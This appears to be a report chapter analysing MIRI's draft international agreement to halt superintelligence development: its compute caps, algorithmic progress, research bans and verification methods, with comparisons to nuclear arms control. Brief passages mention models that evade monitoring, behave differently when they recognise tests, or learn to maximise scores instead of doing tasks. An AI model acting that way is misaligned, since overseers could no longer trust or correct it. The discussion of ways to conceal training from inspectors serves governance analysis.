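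The hardware rule is meant not to affect ordinary users. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own a cluster of roughly that size. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to move it to a monitored site. The chips there could keep running existing models, but the site would have to close if inspectors could not confirm that no prohibited training was taking place.

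The agency could update these numbers as the technology changed, though the United States or China could veto any update. In an emergency, its director could alter the main thresholds for up to 30 days. The agency would also test new models securely to judge whether the limits were still appropriate.

The draft partly answers when such a halt would end. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several conditions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would need to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They think this could take decades, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A government could still argue for years about whether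 anyone had met these conditions.

### Why the limits are so low

The limit is lower than the amount of compute used to train many models already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10^25. The ban would let people keep using all three models but not repeat the training runs that produced them.

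Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expected training methods to improve before any agreement took effect. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at that point would be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount in 2025, so they set the limit low partly to allow for this improvement.

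Whether this is persuasive depends on how large one thinks the risk is. People who agree with Bourgon that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable will want a wide safety margin, while those who think the danger is remote will see the treaty as outlawing the kind of training runs that have already been done without catastrophe.

### What sixteen chips could do

The rule on clusters and the rule on training work together. On the same assumptions as in the earlier 100,000-chip example (10^15 operations a second per H100, at 40% of full speed), sixteen H100s perform

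16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

Dividing the thresholds by this rate gives

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

The same calculation for larger clusters shows why MIRI wants them under supervision:

| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
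| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The largest cluster that could stay outside the monitored sites would reach the level of training that needs approval in less than three weeks. Its owner would break the rules by continuing without approval, but no inspector would be there to see it. The cluster would take five years to reach the level that is banned outright, so MIRI accepts some undetected small-scale training in order to leave small labs alone. A data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the banned level in less than a day.

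These times are approximate. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so training methods that work at this lower precision would cut five years to two and a half. The bigger uncertainty is how capable a model 10^24 FLOP will be able to train by the end of those five years.

### The same ability for less compute

A training cap limits the compute developers use to train a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method such as a better network design, cleaner data or a more efficient way of adjusting the model's numbers, lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A later estimate, in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), is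 about sixfold.

If the trend is steady, it is easy to calculate how long a cap would keep a given ability out of reach. Let

- *C* be the compute that the ability needs today,
- *K* be the cap, and
- *g* be the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

The ability fits under the cap after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *K*) ÷ ln(*g*)

For a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, *C* ÷ *K* is 100. At sixfold progress the gap closes in ln(100) ÷ ln(6), or about 2.6 years. Other starting points give different answers:

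| Compute needed today | Years until it fits under 10^24 at threefold progress | At sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 10^26 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10^28 (hypothetical) | 8.4 | 5.1 |

The last row matters because Bourgon fears future models more than today's. If present methods would need 10^28 FLOP to produce a superintelligence, the cap would hold for about five years at the faster rate. Nobody knows whether that figure is right, or whether present methods could produce one at all.

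An agency could respond by lowering the cap. If progress is sixfold a year, it would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two to keep the same ability out of reach. After three years the cap would be below 10^22, a level at which the draft does not require anyone to ask permission.

The limit on clusters would have to shrink as well. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals 48 to 160 home computers. With sixfold progress a year, the limit would shrink to a single home computer during the third year. With threefold progress, that would take three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

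These calculations probably exaggerate how fast a cap would weaken under a real agreement. Ho and colleagues measured progress in years when developers had a growing number of chips for testing new ideas, and a pause would take most of those chips away. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But existing models would stay in use, and they are increasingly good at doing that research.

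### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

AI companies normally keep their training compute secret, so outsiders had to guess how far the frontier was above any proposed limit. In December 2026 Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. A day later, the LessWrong user backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes post-training, and called it really bad news for agreements that rely on controlling compute.

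Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied more cautiously that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, with later improvements in method bringing the compute for a similar model down to about 10^26. The two readings differ by only about seven months in practice, because at sixfold progress a year, that is how much longer a model that needs three times as much compute stays above the cap.

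The news affects existing rules more immediately. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. This makes the company's case for lowering the threshold somewhat more credible.

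OpenAI's disclosure was about results rather than compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Text comes in short pieces called tokens, and for each one the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

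loss = the average of −ln(*p*)

A lower loss means better predictions. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026 had a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 47% for the right token. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, expresses the same quantity in another way.

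Analysing these figures for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, or 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, and reports that measures of what the models can do had not accelerated as much.

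A training cap would have prevented the part of the fall in loss that came from bigger training runs, but not the part that came from better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes explain most of it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power all at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up when the trend broke, and it would be a mistake to extend the new rate far into the future.

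The published figures also don't separate out the share of the gain that came from compute, so they can't provide a better value for *g*. They do show that the pace can change within months, which a formula with a constant *g* doesn't account for.

### Gains outside pretraining

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while its pretraining stays the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, as Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's figures, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability. The jump was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and scored 127 and 149.

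This is a good reason for the draft to limit post-training separately. Without a separate limit, a developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model that existed before the agreement. The post-training limit is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of that. But 16 unmonitored chips could reach this limit in six months, and reinforcement learning is newer than pretraining, so it may have more room to become efficient.

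Developers can also use more computation each time someone runs a model, and none of it counts as training. Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they write out more steps before answering. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) per token it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would then use 2 × 10^14 operations on an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a thousand times as many, 2 × 10^17, if it first reasoned for a million tokens.

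Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say OpenAI's first reasoning models were an early sign that progress might come to depend less on large training runs, and that their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon but might not be if they waited. They also argue against waiting because once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, limits on training come too late, and governments would have to control everyday use as well.

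A developer might also spread a training run over many sites. In normal training, thousands of chips in one building constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Connections between buildings are much slower, so chips at different sites would spend most of their time waiting. Methods that let each site work alone for longer between exchanges would reduce the waiting.

If those methods worked perfectly, the limit on clusters would be much less effective. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. Five such clusters, with $2.5 million of chips, could reach 10^24 in a year. About 500 could reach 10^26, with 8,000 chips costing $250 million. The run would still be illegal, but every cluster would be small enough to stay outside the monitored sites. In practice, slow connections would waste some of this capacity, and coordinating 500 secret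 sites would be hard. But reaching 10^24 would take only five, which explains why MIRI wants to restrict research into distributed training.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both more computation and better methods, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. The draft therefore restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to reach it. It also restricts research on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The agency could review a project or prohibit it. Countries that signed could not carry out, assist, encourage or share prohibited research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain legal.

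An agency that saw steady progress coming could at least adjust the limits, but a sudden advance would come without warning. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had on its own reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a cap with a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years, and a single advance as large as the transformer would cut this to 2.4 years. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that the cap never applied to it.

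The inspectors who monitored the chips would also help check compliance. Training runs in the middle range could use only approved methods, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar method, it would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues also think enforcement is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

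### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI call restricting research, which is part of their plan, "controversial and normally a bad idea", but say that stopping superintelligence requires it. The restrictions would burden many people who have no interest in superintelligence. For example, a university researcher who found a much cheaper way to train language models, perhaps to help people who can't afford many chips, might be forbidden to publish it.

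MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for a democracy restricting research. Under the Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it. Restricting AI research would be more disruptive, because machine learning has spread through science and industry, whereas bomb design was a small field with few civilian uses.

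Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this and propose narrow authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That argument works only for readers who think someone is likely to build a superintelligence soon. To anyone else, the proposal would definitely expand state power in order to guard against a speculative danger.

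The wording is also a problem, because "significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds and the same discovery can improve both a medical model and a general-purpose one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw a similar line for companies' use of computing power. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way, and that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to evade it. Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet both requirements, but would also stop its safety research. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, so they chose one that errs on the side of including too much.

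Westover and Sheffield's solution only partly applies to MIRI's problem. They treat work that uses little computing power as negligible, which is sensible when the aim is to limit how companies use their chips. A research ban would have to cover such work, because someone could develop the next important method with only a few chips.

Enforcement may be the hardest problem, and it has become harder since MIRI published the draft. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses METR's report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

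If that is right, a government can no longer judge how much research is possible by counting skilled researchers, because a company could have existing models do a growing share of the work. The draft would leave those models in use. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to automate much of AI development could find methods efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware, and that governments would then need to control its use. The draft focuses on preventing training and does not yet contain such controls.

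The acceleration at Anthropic has another possible explanation. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, automated research would matter less, and a strict limit on post-training would matter more.

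Some supporters of an agreement favor openness over secrecy. Under Plan A, a proposal that backslashN describes, developers would publish their improved methods, which would be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. This avoids the drawbacks of censorship, but it requires a wide gap between the clusters that inspectors watch and those they don't. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap is narrower than Plan A's designers thought. Another LessWrong user replied that covert projects would be easier than assumed under Plan A, so the pause could not last as long.

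### Limiting results instead of compute

A compute cap limits ability less as technology progresses, so governments could try to limit ability directly. The perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed in November would do roughly this, and Pachocki would keep each limit in place until developers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's models have already gone below a loss of 0.8, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he can't say what they will be.

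Such a limit would account for better pretraining methods, which a compute cap misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought this made loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. But the limit would miss most of the improvement after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

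A loss limit could restrict the weaker of two models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 compared with 149), so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring system can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point from Kaplan's reply, that companies could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train.

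Companies also measure loss on different texts and divide words into tokens differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. This required OpenAI's permission and a shared way of processing text, which competitors in different countries may not have.

Testing finished models comes closer to measuring what people care about. Kaplan wants to combine several kinds of evidence, including general tests of ability, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new model to build its successor. The tests would catch gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computation during use, if the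 testers knew how to get the models to show them.

However, capability tests become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93% because some of the questions contain errors. Companies then stopped reporting their results. A limit tied to such a test would stop working just as models became capable enough to need one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Test results are even less trustworthy when models recognise that they are being tested.

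A more basic difference is that a limit on compute can be enforced before training starts. An inspector can work out the compute of a planned run from the number of chips and the days they will operate, and can refuse permission. Tests can be run only once a model exists. If the danger begins when a sufficiently capable system first runs inside a company, tests may reveal it only after the developer has run such a system.

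Another option is to limit the share of its computing power that a company devotes to making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which that share falls from 66% to 20%, with about half of the total serving customers. The limit would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run, so it would slow the search for better methods without banning any particular idea. It depends on companies honestly reporting what every chip was used for. Dean and Larsen concede that basic record-keeping would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The system would not cover a secret project that keeps no records.

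For a pause that begins soon, a compute cap is still the strongest candidate for the main rule, because it is the only one of these limits that inspectors could enforce before a model exists and without trusting the developer's account of its abilities. The cap can't be a fixed number, so MIRI's draft has the agency test new models and revise it, but the revisions would have to be fast. If progress is sixfold a year, the cap would need to fall by about 14% every month to keep the same ability out of reach, and either the United States or China could veto each reduction.

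## Checking compliance, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

A cap needs verification because an inspector can refuse permission only for training runs that someone has declared. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on the same problem for decades with nuclear weapons, and Bourgon thinks AI may be the easier case in some ways. He was more specific on Clearer Thinking than in his answer to Lusa, saying that preventing someone from building a very large data centre is "probably" easier than stopping them from building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

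### Chips and uranium

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Uranium ore, which many countries can mine | Silicon, which is everywhere but useless until someone makes it into chips | AI |
| Production equipment | Centrifuges, which Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all managed to build | Lithography machines from one company | AI |
| Visible signs | Test explosions and reactors are easy to detect, but enrichment plants are not | Frontier data centres use as much power as a small city, but small clusters do not | AI, at large scale |
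| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them | Nuclear weapons |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Much of the economy, using the same chips | Nuclear weapons |
| Actors | Governments | Mostly private companies, in a few countries | Unclear |

History supports Bourgon on raw material and equipment. Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and in 2009 Western leaders revealed a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would be much harder to hide, if only because of the power it needs.

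But a much smaller cluster could break MIRI's rules, since 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft agreement's training cap in 29 days. Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, compared one H100's power use to an average home's in a talk about the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). A thousand of them would use about as much power as a large village, and many industrial sites use more. Bourgon's comparison therefore works well for the largest training runs but less well for the smallest ones that MIRI wants to prohibit.

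He concedes that the ease of copying AI models is a serious difference from nuclear weapons. Once a developer publishes a model, he said, someone with four high-end desktop computers may be able to run it. Controls on AI therefore have to work before a dangerous model exists, whereas a country that has learned how to build a bomb still has to make the material for each one.

He also concedes that the danger of nuclear weapons was obvious from the start, because they had destroyed two cities, and that there was little economic reason to want the technology apart from nuclear power. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws a similar contrast between AI and chemical weapons. An inspector who finds the nerve agent sarin has found a weapon, since sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model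 or a cyberweapon.

### Finding existing chips and tracking new ones

Verification would begin with a census of existing chips. Large data centres are easy to find because companies announce them, satellites can photograph them and someone has to supply their electricity. For smaller sites, MIRI would rely on laws requiring owners to report their chips, and on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find the owners who don't. A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could demand a challenge inspection, which the other would have to allow. Scher thinks the census is definitely feasible for big data centres but is unsure about small ones. All these methods exist, though governments have not used them to count AI chips internationally.

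The count would have to be very accurate. Inspectors of nuclear material plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under MIRI's cap, the equivalent might be 1,000 H100s, because that many could complete a banned training run in a month. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so this would be one in 15,000. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100-equivalents. A proper census would be far more accurate, but by itself would be unlikely to rule out a hidden cluster of 1,000.

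Publicity before the census would make this worse. Scher warns that a government that knew inspectors were coming in a year might set aside some chips and build a secret data centre before they arrived.

New chips are easier to track. Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all the processors for AI chips, a figure Scher calls speculative, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, offers a precedent. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Such a system is only a proposal for AI chips. It would show how many chips each factory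 made and who first received them, but not where the chips went next or how they were used.

Location checks could follow a chip after its sale. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report on enforcing export controls, distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. One way to check the location is to send the chip a message and time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

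maximum distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it is not in Beijing. The real limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre. A slow response proves little, since the network may have caused the delay, and even a fast one doesn't show what the chip is computing. Bourgon said in May that prototypes based on current chips already have most of the hardware they need for location checks.

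### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors could start with simple methods. Bourgon said that if Presidents Xi and Trump became worried enough to act today, they could send people into data centres and have third parties accepted by both sides inspect them. Inspectors could count the chips, see how they are connected and confirm that a cluster is switched off, but they could not see what a working chip was computing. Bourgon acknowledges that low-tech checks would therefore be more disruptive, since a rule that inspectors can enforce by eye has to forbid some harmless work as well.

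The techniques for checking compliance are available now, but there is no inspectorate to use them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected.

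They also examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did. The three therefore recommend a new organisation that monitors computing continuously and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. MIRI's draft combines both approaches by creating an international agency and requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored training run.

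### Telling training from ordinary use

If a pause left existing models in use, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running an already trained model). One difference is how much the chips communicate. In a common method of training on many chips, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, then exchanges adjustments to the model with the other groups.

If the model has 100 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, one exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes a second, an exchange takes two seconds, and 100,000 exchanges take a little over two days. If inspectors limited the connections between groups to 0.1 gigabytes a second, the same exchanges would take more than six years. An answer to a user's question may be only a few kilobytes, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary use.

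Inspectors would not need to read any data to use this method. They would learn that the chips were unsuited to one kind of large training run, but not what the chips were doing. The limit would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication. Connections with limited speed exist, but using them to enforce an agreement is still at the research stage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published a project on reducing the method's risks in July 2026.

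A second approach is to detect training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built prototype software that does this, according to MIRI's summary of six papers for a 2026 workshop. They also describe a way to build versions that detect training disguised as other work. Like the connection limits, this approach keeps the data on the chip private. The software would have to be very accurate to be useful on a large scale. If inspectors checked 10,000 innocent jobs a day and the software wrongly flagged 1%, they would have 100 false alarms to investigate every day.

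The third approach asks the owner to keep a record of everything the chips did, then repeats a random sample of the work on other machines. If a fraction *f* of the recorded jobs are false and an inspector repeats *n* of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1% of the entries false, repeating 300 jobs gives a 95% chance of catching one. With 0.1% false, it takes about 3,000.

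This assumes that a repeated job gives exactly the same result, but computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An inspector who has to accept small differences may miss information hidden in them. In one of the six papers, which won the workshop's best paper award, Naci Cankaya showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware, if they know the details of the owner's hardware and software. This removes one technical obstacle, but repeating recorded jobs still can't reveal work that the owner left out of the record.

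A device at the edge of the data centre could help with that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, describes a gateway on every cable that carries data in or out. It would send inspectors a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The inspectors couldn't read the data, but they could ask the owner to produce it again and check it against the hash. This would make it much harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building. The device exists only as a design, but its inventors think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

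Several groups are trying to combine such methods into a working system. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes one that rival countries could quickly add to existing data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could probably verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its approach would use special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre that could check sensitive records without revealing them. That is encouraging for Bourgon's long-term plan but less so for a pause that has to begin soon, because such a pause would depend on the low-tech methods.

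### Building the checks into hardware

Bourgon would prefer the chips themselves to show what they are doing. He suggested a software update that gives each chip a licence, which it would have to renew online every month or so to keep working. The chip might also run a program that permits only certain kinds of work. He thinks most of this is possible with current chips. The difficulty is making them tamper-resistant enough to sell to someone who wants to remove the controls.

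Scher is more cautious. He calls hardware controls the "gold standard" but sees major security problems, because the chips' owner may be a government with plenty of time, money and expertise. One proposal is to put each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure that performs the checks and destroys the chip if anyone interferes with it. Researchers are working on such enclosures, but no country can yet rely on them to enforce an agreement.

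A monthly licence would also be too slow by itself, since a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap in less than a day. Bourgon would reply that if a whole data centre stopped reporting, the other side would at least know where to look. The agreement would then need inspectors who could get there within hours, or licences that lasted only hours.

Hardware controls can reveal a chip's location and, if they work as intended, what kind of computation it is doing. They would not cover any chip whose owner never installed them, which at first would mean nearly every chip in the world.

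### Can a developer hide a training run?

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that the inputs to training are general-purpose and that the incentive to cheat is enormous, because whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. Anthropic thinks verification may still be possible in principle, and cites the INF Treaty as a complex system that worked. But it says such systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and "we don't have that long."

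This is compatible with Bourgon's view, because he was comparing data centres with centrifuges, not missile silos. A silo is a large fixed structure that a satellite can photograph, while a centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary factory. A large training run could easily be harder to find than a silo but easier to find than a centrifuge plant.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the newsletter that welcomed Anthropic's essay, does not address the essay's point about concealment, but the institute's technical work does. MIRI accepts that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it proposes controlling the hardware instead. Chips have many uses, but a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive ones, along with power and people.

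A training run spread over many small clusters is harder to detect. Rahman simulated this and found that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware, all of it in clusters too small to trigger monitoring. The rough calculation in the previous section, which ignored slow connections between clusters, gave a figure of $250 million. Even $4 billion would not deter a government or large company that badly wanted a frontier model. Rahman concludes that limits on training would need support from chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

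MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that, with such support, the operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. The two findings are compatible. Small clusters get around the size limit, but someone still has to obtain thousands of chips and keep many sites secret, and inspectors who found one site might trace the rest. Nobody has tried this against a determined government, so how likely inspectors are to succeed is a matter of judgement.

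Secret research would be harder to detect than secret training. Scher describes his plan for checking a research ban as a "kitchen sink" of interviews, intelligence gathering, auditors inside companies and whistleblowers, and says he isn't sure it would all work. In a later paper he examined more than 20 methods and found whistleblower protection the easiest to introduce, because it needs no new technology. It would be less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to check how people were using existing models.

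A government's incentive to cheat depends on whether it believes it could control a superintelligence. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over other countries, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would have little reason to build one in secret, but a government that expected to control its superintelligence would have the incentive Anthropic describes. Other countries would not know which of these a government believed.

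### When checking reveals too much

The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says countries should be able to verify claims about AI without exposing proprietary information or weakening a system's security. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this may be the hardest part of verification. To check a training run, an inspector may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. But the same information can reveal how quickly a country could increase its computing power, which sites do military work and how a company trains its models.

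Daley describes a vicious circle. A country that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because AI that can spot a forbidden training run in a set of records can also extract more secrets from them.

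Something similar happened with nuclear tests in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientific calculation showed that either number was right. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

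Privacy-preserving methods such as the gateway and connection limits are meant to break this circle by giving inspectors an answer without the underlying data. Daley accepts that they could reduce the problem, but says it is still conjecture whether they would work against a hostile government. He wants countries to test them together before negotiating positions become fixed. Seismologists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but AI negotiators would not have that long.

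Critics of a pause see a more basic obstacle. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) says that the difficulty is getting rival states to commit to an institution, which they must do before it can check anything, rather than knowing what to build. The group learned this from trying to create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It adds that a working pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing around the world. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also thinks Anthropic understated the barriers, and notes that the company's discussion of a slowdown never mentions China.

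### What the nuclear agreements achieved

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states, and these countries promised to work towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 190 countries belong to the treaty.

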